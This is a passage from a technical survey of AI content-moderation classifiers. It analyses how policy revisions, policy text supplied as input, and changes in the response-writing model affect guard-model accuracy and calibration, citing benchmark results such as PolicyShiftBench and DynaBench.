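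*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of new policy exceptions using 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A policy revision based on four exemption rules then changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not their content. A fine-tuned classifier's average precision across the four levels fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

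The classifier's recall for safe posts fell from 85.0% to 67.5%, which is the over-blocking one would expect from new exceptions. But its precision for those posts also fell, from 78.1% to 66.7%. If its verdicts had stayed the same, new exceptions alone could not have lowered precision, because any post it had correctly called safe would still be safe. Either the revision also made some labels stricter, or the classifier changed some of its verdicts. It could have changed them because Lu and colleagues included policy information in its training context.

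Replacing a whole policy has the least predictable effect. A company that moves a classifier from a social network to a bank may no longer want to block crude jokes, but it will want to catch insider trading. The classifier then blocks too many jokes and misses messages about insider trading.

### Why a fixed classifier keeps enforcing the old policy

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so if the policy isn't part of its input, editing the policy later doesn't change its scores. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a configurable moderation platform, describes the policy in traditional guard models, including Qwen3Guard, as fixed during training or evaluation.

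The loss of accuracy follows from two numbers. Let φ be the share of exchanges whose label flips, and let a be the classifier's accuracy on those exchanges under the old policy. Each correct verdict on a flipped exchange becomes wrong and each wrong one becomes correct, so accuracy on them goes from a to 1 − a. Verdicts on all other exchanges are as good as before. Overall accuracy therefore changes from A to

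$$A' = A - \varphi\,(2a - 1)$$

In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,000 exchanges are newly permitted, so φ is 0.06. The classifier had correctly flagged all 60 under the old policy, so a is 1 and accuracy falls by six points. A classifier that had guessed at random on those 60 would have lost no accuracy on average. A classifier therefore loses more accuracy the better it has learned the part of the old policy that changes.

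Calibration suffers at whichever scores the flipped exchanges have. If a score of q was correct under the old policy, the true unsafe share at that score becomes

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{unsafe} \mid f = q) = q + u(q) - v(q)$$

where u(q) is the share of exchanges at that score that went from safe to unsafe, and v(q) is the share that went the other way. In the example, v(0.9) is 0.3, which gives the 60% in the earlier table. An added clause mostly affects low scores, because the classifier learned to treat the newly banned content as safe. Its "safe" verdicts become overconfident, and an operator who sends only doubtful cases to human reviewers will let most of the new violations through unseen.

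### Wrong according to which policy?

When Anthropic's rules changed on September 15, 2025, blocking an honest campaign speech went from correct to incorrect, even though the speech and the classifier stayed the same. Calling a verdict a false alarm, or a classifier 90% accurate, is therefore meaningless without naming the policy and its version.

Naming the public document may not be enough. The Independent reported that the published text of Meta's 2025 revision only summarizes the rules moderators enforce, which are far more detailed and usually secret. An outside researcher who labels posts from the public text could therefore count a verdict as an error when it correctly follows the internal rules. Benchmark labels raise a similar problem because they also reflect a policy, which the builders may not have written down.

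Measuring a classifier requires a policy, because someone has to write down what counts as harmful before annotators can label anything. This holds even if some content is harmful, and a classifier is right to flag it, whatever a company's rules say. Such harm may be a good reason to criticise the company's policy, but annotators would need another policy to label it.

### One set of images under five policies

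In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SafeEditBench, a benchmark that keeps the images fixed while the policy changes. They took harmful images from an existing test set and used Google's image editor to remove or alter the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. This gave pairs of nearly identical images. People then labelled all the images under five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. No image is unsafe under L1, and 59% are unsafe under L5. For example, a picture of a couple embracing is unsafe under L5, and one of self-harm is safe under L1.

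Google's Gemini model wrote the five policies, and they do not form a simple scale. L2 bans gory footage of real accidents posted to shock viewers, but none of the six rules in L3, the next level up, covers it. Those rules concern nudity, incitement to violence, false medical claims, self-harm and dangerous stunts, harassment, and deceptive advertising. Going up a level is therefore closer to replacing the whole policy than to changing how severe content must be to violate it.

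Piao and colleagues trained a Qwen vision-language model on the labels of a single policy and then tested it on all five, with the relevant policy text in the prompt. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and gets a reward when the verdict is correct. The table gives F1 for every level except L1, where it gives accuracy because F1 is undefined when nothing is unsafe.

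| Training | L1 (accuracy) | L2 (F1) | L3 (F1) | L4 (F1) | L5 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement, L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Supervised, L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
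| Reinforcement, L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model fine-tuned on L1 called every image safe, so it scored 100% on L1 and caught no violations under any other policy, even with that policy in its prompt. If the training images were all safe under L1, as the test images are, the correct answer in training was always "safe", and the model could learn to give it without using the image or the policy. The result shows how badly training on a single label can go, but it is weaker evidence about classifiers whose training policy forbids something.

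Supervised training on L5 also reduced L1 accuracy from 47.5% to 40.7% and L2 F1 from 20.6 to 19.2, while slightly raising F1 on L3 and L4. Piao and colleagues describe the losses on L1 and L2 as severe, but the starting model's scores were already low. The L1 percentages are all consistent with a test on 118 images, which would make the L1 loss eight images. A more informative result is that the trained model passed 41% of the images under L1, which permits everything, and L5 counts the same share as safe. A model that applied L5 regardless of its prompt would produce this result. However, the starting model's 47.5% was not far from that share, so the match may be a coincidence.

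Training on L4 gives better evidence of harm from a policy change. After supervised training on L4, the model's F1 on L5 fell from 70.3 to 58.4, and it passed more images under L1. Both changes suggest that the model had learned L4's more lenient standard and missed violations of the stricter policy.

Reinforcement learning avoided the collapse on L1, and Piao and colleagues conclude that it reduces overfitting to the training policy. But the model also learned less from it, and no score moved more than about five points from the starting model's, even on the policy used in training. On L5, supervised training raised F1 by 14 points and reinforcement learning by 2.5, while both methods had similar losses on L1 and L2. Averaged over all five columns, the supervised L5 model scores 51.6 and the reinforcement-trained one 48.6. Much of reinforcement learning's apparent robustness in this experiment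 may therefore come from how little it changed the model.

F1 also depends on what share of the images is unsafe, so scores in different columns aren't comparable. On L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 74. Of the seven models in the table, only the one fine-tuned on L5 scored higher.

A specialised guard model also kept applying its training policy. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matches its training data, but it passed only 16% of the SafeEditBench images under L1. In one example, it marked a museum display of a revolver as unsafe under a policy that explicitly allowed historical and educational displays of guns.

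Because the images stay fixed, neither new content nor a new source can explain the differences between policies. But the test is small and covers only images, and two of its five policies are deliberately extreme. It measures verdicts rather than probabilities, so it doesn't show how a policy change affects calibration.

### Different rules for different domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real rules on a much larger scale in *POLY-GUARD*. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. For each rule, a language model with few safety restrictions wrote examples that break it. They then used a second prompt to edit each example just enough to make its purpose harmless. The dataset has over 100,000 items, and they tested 19 guard models on it. The table gives F1 for six of them, including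 IBM's Granite Guardian.

| Guard model | EU AI Act | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 11.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| WildGuard | 56.6 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Aegis Permissive | 42.2 | 48.2 | 25.9 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 51.9 | 75.4 | 52.1 | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

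Llama Guard 4's scores range from 5.3 on the EU AI Act to 83.5 on cybersecurity, and even Granite Guardian's vary by 27 points. Scores also differ within a domain. On rules taken from Instagram, the average F1 of all the guard models was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Most errors were missed violations. On social media items, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479.

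One would expect guard models that never learned these rules to miss violations, but Poly-Guard can't show that this is the cause, because its content changes along with the policy. Its finance items are about finance and its law items are about law. Llama Guard 4 may do badly on the EU AI Act because its training policy permits what the Act forbids, or because it recognises the conduct less easily in that setting. The unsafe items also include veiled violations, which could be hard to spot under any policy. Researchers would need to label the same items under several of the policies to separate these explanations.

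Comparisons within a column avoid part of this problem, since every model is tested on the same items under the same policy. Aegis Defensive, the version that treats ambiguous content as unsafe, scored higher than Permissive in every domain, and its F1 on law was twice as high. The choice of how to treat one ambiguous category therefore made a large difference on rules that neither version had been trained to enforce. Newer models do not necessarily have better coverage. Between versions 2 and 4 of Llama Guard, F1 rose from 49.7 to 62.1 on messaging platforms' rules but fell from 47.8 to 5.3 on the EU AI Act.

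Kang and colleagues did not measure calibration. Several commercial guard models return no score, and the team saw no clear evidence that the other models' token probabilities are calibrated estimates of harm.

### How much traffic lies near a disputed line

Nearly every policy forbids bomb-making instructions and sexual images of children. If policies agree on serious harm, a change of policy may matter only for less serious content. Some evidence supports this. Kang and colleagues added adversarial text to items based on the EU AI Act and found that guard models held up better on practices the Act bans outright than on those it regulates less strictly. They suggest that the worst categories have clearer meanings. In addition, the most striking failures in SafeEditBench come from policies that few companies would adopt.

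Even if the sceptic is right that a policy change affects only a small share of traffic, it can affect a large share of violations, with consequences for users and reviewers. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on a million exchanges, of which 20,000 are unsafe. If a new policy permits 5,000 of those, only 0.5% of all labels flip and accuracy is still 99.5%, but precision drops from 100% to 75%, so one block in four is now a mistake. If the new policy instead bans 5,000 exchanges that used to be safe, recall drops from 100% to 80%.

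Existing datasets do not show how much ordinary traffic would be labelled differently under a different policy. Ambiguous content makes up 12% of the Aegis test set. Lu and colleagues' exemptions changed 20% of their labels, but they studied a single contentious subject. In PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark from *PolicyShiftGuard*, 262 of 265 images are acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others, but its builders deliberately chose images near policy boundaries.

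A direct estimate would need a random sample of live exchanges, each labelled under both policies. The sample has to include content that the classifier passed, because most newly banned material will be there. If the policy change flips 0.5% of labels, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 50 flipped exchanges, enough to place the true share between roughly 0.36% and 0.64%. Reviewers would also need to label part of the sample twice under the same policy. If they change their minds on 1% of those exchanges, their inconsistency would hide a real difference of 0.5%. Recording the severity of each flipped exchange would test the sceptic's other premise, that policies disagree only about minor harm.

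The classifier's own scores can't replace this sample. A score near 0.5 marks content that was hard to judge under the old policy, but the new policy may change the correct answer for content that was easy to judge. A classifier trained on ordinary social media rules would probably rate a photograph of a couple kissing as almost certainly safe, yet L5 forbids it.

Platforms' public statistics give only indirect evidence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common violations are, how much content the company acts on, and how much it restores after appeals. A rise in restored posts soon after a rule is relaxed would suggest that classifiers are still enforcing the old version. A fall in the reported number of violations would be harder to interpret, because it could mean users are behaving better or fewer things now count as violations.

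## Making a classifier follow a policy it was not trained on

When a policy changes, the operator can collect new labels and retrain the classifier, but must do so again after every revision. The main alternative is to put the policy text in the classifier's input, so that the operator only has to edit the text.

### The policy as part of the input

Such a classifier takes as input the rules, the conversation, and a question asking whether the conversation breaks any rule. In the earlier notation, the score becomes f(x, r, c), where c is the policy text. A change in c can change the score even if the prompt x and the response r stay the same.

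The idea dates back at least to 2023, when Llama Guard's developers proposed that other companies could adapt it by replacing its harm categories with their own. Later results have been poor. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.131 for Llama Guard 3 on DynaBench, the test set of custom rules that accompanies *DynaGuard*. A general-purpose Llama model of the same size, not trained as a guard, scored 0.734.

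The likely reason is that ordinary training does little to teach a model to use the policy. If every training example comes with the same policy, the policy text carries no information about the label, and a model can do just as well by ignoring it. Adding more policies helps only when they assign different labels to the same content. If 95% of the training examples would have the same label under every policy, a model can get those right from the content alone, and only the other 5% teach it to use the policy.

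### Verdicts that ignore the rules

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether verdicts depend on the rules supplied. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply custom rules, switched correctly in 36% of cases. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B switched correctly in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training weakened an ability that general models keep.

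The comparison between models is less certain than it appears from those figures. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.9% with the full list, so it missed most violations. If its 64% includes conversations that it had already called safe, that figure overstates how closely the model follows the rules. DynaGuard-8B's result is poor whether or not such conversations are counted.

When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list of rules, all three models defaulted to "safe" and their F1 fell below 6%. The models therefore respond to whether a policy is present, but less reliably to what it contains. Shuffling the rules, which should make no difference, also cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

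Other evidence is more encouraging. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a guard model that checks whether web agents, programs that carry out tasks on websites, comply with policies. Its developers trained it on four domains at a time and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was about 93% on the domains it was trained on and 90.8% on the unfamiliar ones. The developers take this as evidence that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts, but a model using a shortcut that worked in all five domains would also pass this test. Transfer to a different benchmark seems harder. In a test reported in *UniGuard*, adding policies from one benchmark to the training data raised the model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, with little gain on two others.

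### Dropping and inserting rules during training

One remedy is to vary the policy during training, so that the correct label sometimes depends on the policy's text. Llama Guard dropped categories from the policy at random and relabelled a conversation as safe if the category it violated had been dropped. This teaches the model that content can become acceptable when a rule is removed, but not that it can become unacceptable when a rule is added.

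Jiang and colleagues use a reasoning model to write two new categories for each conversation, one that the conversation violates and one that it doesn't. Adding the violated category to the policy can change the label from safe to unsafe, while adding the other leaves the label unchanged, so the classifier can't treat every unfamiliar category as a sign of a violation. The correct label follows from the edit, so no person has to label anything.

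Jiang and colleagues also generate guidelines of different strictness. A language model splits a category such as violence into subcategories, ranks them by severity, and writes guidelines that forbid only the worst few. Training then rewards the classifier for ordering two versions of a guideline correctly. Since the guidelines don't always have the intended strictness, they keep a pair only if a statistical test indicates that the stricter version catches more than 95% of what the looser one catches.

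The result is a reward model, meant for training chatbots, but it also works as a classifier. Its F1 was 0.758 on DynaBench and 0.946 on CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with custom policies for users such as a game developer and a public prosecutor. Without the dropping and inserting, these scores fell to 0.692 and 0.815. The original Llama model, before this training, already scored 0.734 and 0.814, so the full method improved results a lot on CoSApien but only slightly on DynaBench.

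Even this model treats a missing rule very differently from an explicit permission. Jiang and colleagues took conversations that violate exactly one category and compared three versions of the policy:

| Policy text for the violated category | Share of conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Forbids the content | 84.3% |
| Category removed | 71.8% |
| Explicitly permits the content | 13.5% |

Removing the category left nothing in the policy that forbade the content, but the model still flagged more than 70% of conversations. An operator who relaxes a rule should therefore write an explicit permission instead of deleting the rule, and check that no older clause contradicts the permission. For violent content, the model flagged 94.6% of conversations under a ban, 0.6% under a permission, and 31.9% when the policy contained both.

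Existing datasets that define harm differently are another source of variety. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, trained a guard model for the gaming platform Roblox on more than 384,000 examples. They kept each dataset's categories and definitions instead of converting them to one scheme. They also varied the order of the model's reasoning, label and category so that it would not depend on a single output format. Li and colleagues went further and built a training set meant to give every example a different policy list.

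### PolicyShiftBench

Most test sets can't show whether a model follows the policy, because each item has only one correct label. PolicyShiftBench, the image benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard*, pairs each of its 265 images with an average of about 7.5 different sets of policies, for 2,000 instances in total. It covers seven risk categories, including nudity, violence, privacy and cultural sensitivity. A policy combines one category with one setting. For example, a photograph of a beef burger and a glass of beer passes the "Western standard" policy, but the halal and kosher policy blocks it for the beer, and the Indian market policy blocks it for the beef.

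The builders separate what an image shows from whether a policy allows it. Three vision models answer 53 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it contains an alcoholic drink, and the builders keep the majority answer. A short program then applies each policy's rule to the answers. Every prompt contains seven policies, one per category, and the correct label is "unsafe" if any of them blocks the image. So if two prompts about the same image have different labels, it is because their policies differ.

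The benchmark has two halves of 1,000 instances each, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe labels:

- The Adaptive split has 130 images and 16 policies, which also appear in PolicyShiftGuard's training data.
- The Shift split has 152 images and 12 policies that do not. One of them, for an identity-verification service, reverses the usual privacy rule by blocking every image that does not contain an identity document or bank card.

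The builders also introduce a Policy Shift Score (PSS). They group instances that share an image and a target category, then find every pair within a group whose correct labels differ. A pair counts only if the model gets both sides right:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both verdicts correct}}{\text{pairs in } g}$$

Here 𝒢 is the set of groups with at least one such pair. If one policy permits an image and two forbid it, the group has two pairs. A model that always blocks is right on two of the three instances, but its score for that group is zero. Tossing a coin would give a PSS of about 25, so a model that scores far below that is giving the same verdict under both policies.

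| Model | Adaptive accuracy | Shift accuracy | Adaptive F1 | Shift F1 | Adaptive PSS | Shift PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1 | 52.3 | 63.6 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2 | 58.0 | 61.7 | 37.1 | 32.1 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
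| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 91.1 | – | – |

The specialised guard models almost never changed their verdict correctly when the policy changed. GuardReasoner-VL-3B's F1 was 63.6, lower than the 66.7 that a model would get by flagging everything, with an accuracy of 50%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its PSS was still close to what a coin toss would score.

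Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B into PolicyShiftGuard-7B raised its average PSS over the Adaptive and Shift splits from 4.8 to 72.1. However, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy was 16 points lower on the Shift split than on the Adaptive split. People, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all did better on the Shift split, so its unfamiliar policies are not harder in general. PolicyShiftGuard-7B probably memorized some of its training policies as well as learning how to follow a policy.

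Gemini had no training on the benchmark's policies, yet it beat PolicyShiftGuard-7B on the Shift split by 8 points in accuracy and 7 in F1. PolicyShiftGuard-7B led by 14 points on PSS. The measures can rank the models differently because PSS gives every group equal weight, regardless of how many instances it contains. PolicyShiftGuard-7B takes 164 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about six seconds for Gemini.

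### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard's training has two stages. The first uses 3,000 examples and randomises the order of the policies, their names, and the number assigned to each category. Without the randomisation, a model could learn, for instance, that the first policy in the list always forbids nudity.

The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. Both members of a pair have the same image and target category, but one policy blocks the image and the other permits it. An ordinary training loss treats each prompt separately. The developers add a loss that compares the two:

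$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,s(q^{+}) - s(q^{-})\,]\bigr)$$

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe", q⁺ is the prompt with the blocking policy, q⁻ is the prompt with the permitting one, and m is the required gap between their scores. If m is 0.5 and the scores are 0.9 for q⁺ and 0.8 for q⁻, the loss is 0.4. A model that ignores the policy text gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always m.

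The developers also trained versions with parts of the method missing. Adding randomisation to plain fine-tuning raised the 7B model's average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9 but lowered its Shift PSS from 67.2 to 57.5. The second stage then raised average F1 to 76.9 and Shift PSS to 70.4, so the full method's PSS on held-out policies was only about three points higher than plain fine-tuning's. The second stage also lowered Adaptive PSS from 83.1 to 73.8. For the 3B model, it raised average F1 by less than a point and slightly lowered Shift PSS.

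The paper credits the pair loss with raising the 7B model's average F1 by 17.7 points. That figure compares the full method with a second stage trained on the same data without the pair loss, which lowered F1 from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2. The full method's gain over the first stage alone is four points. The drop to 59.2 still shows that matched examples can do harm if the loss treats them separately.

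### Editing the policy and the behaviour

A model trained only on edited policies could learn a different shortcut, such as judging how strict a policy sounds without checking what happened. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, therefore edit both. Their training set has 10,939 examples, mostly records of AI agents using tools, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. They make three kinds of edit:

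- Policy edits change a permission, condition, threshold or exception while the agent's actions stay the same.
- Behaviour edits keep the policy but change the facts, such as whether the user had authorised an action or whether the agent refused.
- Structural edits reorder or rename the rules, or add relevant rules that the agent did not break. The verdict should keep the same meaning.

Small details can determine whether an agent broke a rule. An agent that tries to delete a file but gets an error has broken a rule against attempting deletion, but not a rule against completing it. AdaGuard must also list every rule the agent broke, which makes it harder to get credit for guessing the verdict correctly.

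Feng and colleagues tested the models on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, their own set of 1,000 examples. The table gives the accuracy of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |

AdaGuard-8B was trained from Qwen3Guard, which kept using its own fixed categories even when given the custom policy and caught only 6 of DynaBench's 267 violations. The training made a large difference. But AdaGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other on the test set from their own developers, and GPT-5.2 and the hosted model Jev beat both on DynaBench. This matches the results on PolicyShiftBench, where specialised training worked best on policies like those in training.

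The results don't show how much the edits contributed, because Feng and colleagues did not train a version without them. Reinforcement learning, the last step in AdaGuard's training, seems to have added little. The 8B model already scored 88.4% on AdaptiveSafety before that step, and the 4B model's accuracy fell slightly after it. All the figures come from single runs.

### Reasoning over the policy

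OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons in writing before each verdict. Each input came with several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's moderation dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
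|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The model's accuracy on individual policies can be higher than its multi-policy accuracy of 46.3%, which counts only the cases where it judges every policy correctly. If it judges each of k policies correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all k right with probability aᵏ. A score of 46.3% would then correspond to 85.7% accuracy per policy with five policies, and 92.6% with ten. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, and errors are unlikely to be independent. Without assuming independence, average accuracy per policy with five policies could be as low as 46.3%, if the model got every policy wrong whenever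 it failed, or as high as 89.3%, if it got only one wrong each time.

The measure also magnifies differences between models. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 14 points higher on this measure than gpt-oss-120b, the model it was built on, but only about 2.5 points higher on each of the public datasets. Comparing models within the column is still useful because the test was the same for every model. The comparison suggests that training a model to reason from policies improves how well it applies several at once.

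Written reasoning doesn't always help. On PolicyShiftBench it raised the average PSS of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per verdict from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. A 7B PolicyShiftGuard model trained to reason before answering had an average F1 12 points lower than the version that answered directly. Jiang and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.664 on DynaBench for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, below the 0.734 of the much smaller Llama model that answered without reasoning.

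OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard, and that such training may be worth the effort for complex risks. *BARRED* starts from the same trade-off, that a classifier trained for one custom policy is accurate and cheap to run but needs expensive labels. It tries to lower the cost by generating training examples and having several AI agents debate them. A dedicated classifier suits a stable policy with a lot of traffic. When the policy is revised, some of the training labels become wrong, and the operator must find and replace them or correct the classifier's output, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations.

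### Calibration under each policy

Most of this research measures only verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* reports accuracy, F1, PSS and speed. Feng and colleagues report accuracy, F1 and whether the classifier lists exactly the rules that were broken. OpenAI reports multi-policy accuracy and F1. None of these measurements shows whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation under the policy supplied.

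Jiang and colleagues do measure calibration, with smooth ECE, which averages over nearby scores instead of sorting them into bins.

| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuard's test set | CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.141 | 0.076 | 0.177 |
| Their model, neither method | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.141 |
| Their model, strictness pairs only | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.123 |
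| Their model, both methods | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.076 |

"Both methods" means strictness pairs plus dropping and inserting categories. The full model was the best calibrated on CoSApien, whose policies it was not trained on, but its calibration error there was more than four times its error on BeaverTails, which supplied part of its training data. Jiang and colleagues credit the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but their figures support this only for WildGuard's test set. On the other two test sets, adding the dropped and inserted categories reduced the error more than the strictness pairs did.

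These figures pool all the policies in a dataset, which can hide serious errors. Suppose a classifier ignores the policy and gives 200 exchanges a score of 0.6. Half of them come with a strict policy, under which 90% are unsafe, and half with a lenient one, under which 30% are. Overall, 60% are unsafe, so the classifier appears perfectly calibrated, although its score is 30 points off under both policies. A calibrated policy-conditioned score has to satisfy a stronger condition, for every policy c and every score q:

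$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid f(x, r, c) = q,\; c) = q$$

Checking this requires separate labels for each policy. If 90% of exchanges with a score of 0.9 are truly unsafe, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 140 labelled exchanges with that score. A company with 28 policies would need about 3,900 labels to check that one score, and it would have none for a policy that takes effect today.

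Operators can run a weaker check without labels. If one policy forbids everything another forbids and more, no exchange should get a lower unsafe score under the stricter policy. Jiang and colleagues tested their model on pairs of this kind, and it ordered 78% of them correctly on BeaverTails and 65% on WildGuard's data. Llama Guard 3 ordered 65% and 53% correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Correct ordering is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, because scores of 0.98 and 0.97 can be in the right order and both be far too high.

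Training a model to separate policies more sharply can make its probabilities less reliable. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a loss that required a gap between the scores for a stricter and a looser guideline. As they raised the required gap from 0 to 1, calibration error (smooth ECE) on CoSApien rose from 0.067 to 0.145, and F1 fell from 0.890 to 0.757. PolicyShiftGuard's pair loss also enforces a gap, so operators may need to recalibrate its scores before using them as probabilities.

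## A different model writes the responses

A company can replace its chatbot while keeping the same content policy and users. This is a response-source shift, a change in P(r | x, s). The new source may be another company's model, a new version of the old one, the same model with different settings, or a person.

### What differs between sources

Sources differ in several ways that can affect a classifier:

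- Refusal style. One model declines in a sentence, while another explains its reasons or offers something harmless instead.
- Length. A long answer can bury one harmful passage in pages of harmless text.
- Partial compliance. Some models mix warnings with real information, which makes the correct label harder to settle.
- Formatting. The same content can arrive as a list, a report or a story.
- Visible reasoning. Some models show their working, which can contain harmful details that the final answer leaves out.
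- The share of harmful answers.

The share of harmful answers can differ widely between models. For *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), three annotators judged six models' answers to the same 939 risky prompts. Llama 2 gave 3 harmful answers, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16, GPT-4 23, Vicuna 52 and ChatGLM2 85, so prevalence ranged from 0.3% to 9.1%. Switching from Llama 2 to ChatGLM2 multiplies the odds of harm at every score by 31, according to the earlier formula for a change in prevalence. A score of 0.1 that correctly meant a 10% chance of harm for Llama 2 would mean a 78% chance for ChatGLM2, even if the two models' harmful answers looked exactly alike.

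Visible reasoning lowers guard models' performance by a smaller but fairly consistent amount. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 outputs from four reasoning models. Average F1 was 70.5 on the final answers and 66.3 on the reasoning. Prevalence doesn't explain the gap, because 45% of the answers and 46% of the reasoning texts were unsafe. WildGuard's F1 fell by ten points and the best guard model's by two, while four of the 18 did slightly better on the reasoning. Three language models supplied most of the labels by majority vote, so some of the guard models' apparent errors may be labelling errors. *ReasoningShield* (2025) attributes the difficulty to training data that contains questions and answers but no reasoning.

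### Ten response models

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models separately for each model that wrote the responses. They used responses to jailbreak prompts from the validation set of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. They kept the ten models with enough responses, which together wrote 540. The table gives results, in percent, for three of the guard models.

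| Response model | Responses | Llama Guard F1 | Llama Guard ECE | Aegis Defensive ECE | WildGuard F1 | WildGuard ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 69 | 44.4 | 10.5 | 40.8 | 80.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen | 62 | 66.7 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 91.3 | 9.2 |
| Orca 2 | 65 | 62.7 | 26.4 | 33.9 | 84.8 | 20.1 |
| Baichuan 2 | 64 | 57.8 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 82.0 | 22.1 |
| Koala | 59 | 74.6 | 27.4 | 31.3 | 81.6 | 37.3 |
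| Vicuna | 68 | 64.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 89.9 | 11.2 |
| Zephyr | 33 | 72.7 | 38.5 | 30.9 | 94.5 | 21.3 |
| OpenChat | 38 | 60.6 | 40.3 | 30.9 | 88.9 | 25.4 |
| Starling | 37 | 66.7 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 92.5 | 18.6 |
| Solar | 45 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 88.5 | 15.5 |

Llama Guard's expected calibration error ranges from 10.5% on Llama 2's responses to 49.4% on Solar's, and WildGuard's ranges from 9.2% on Qwen's to 37.3% on Koala's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reliability of guard models varies with the model that wrote the responses.

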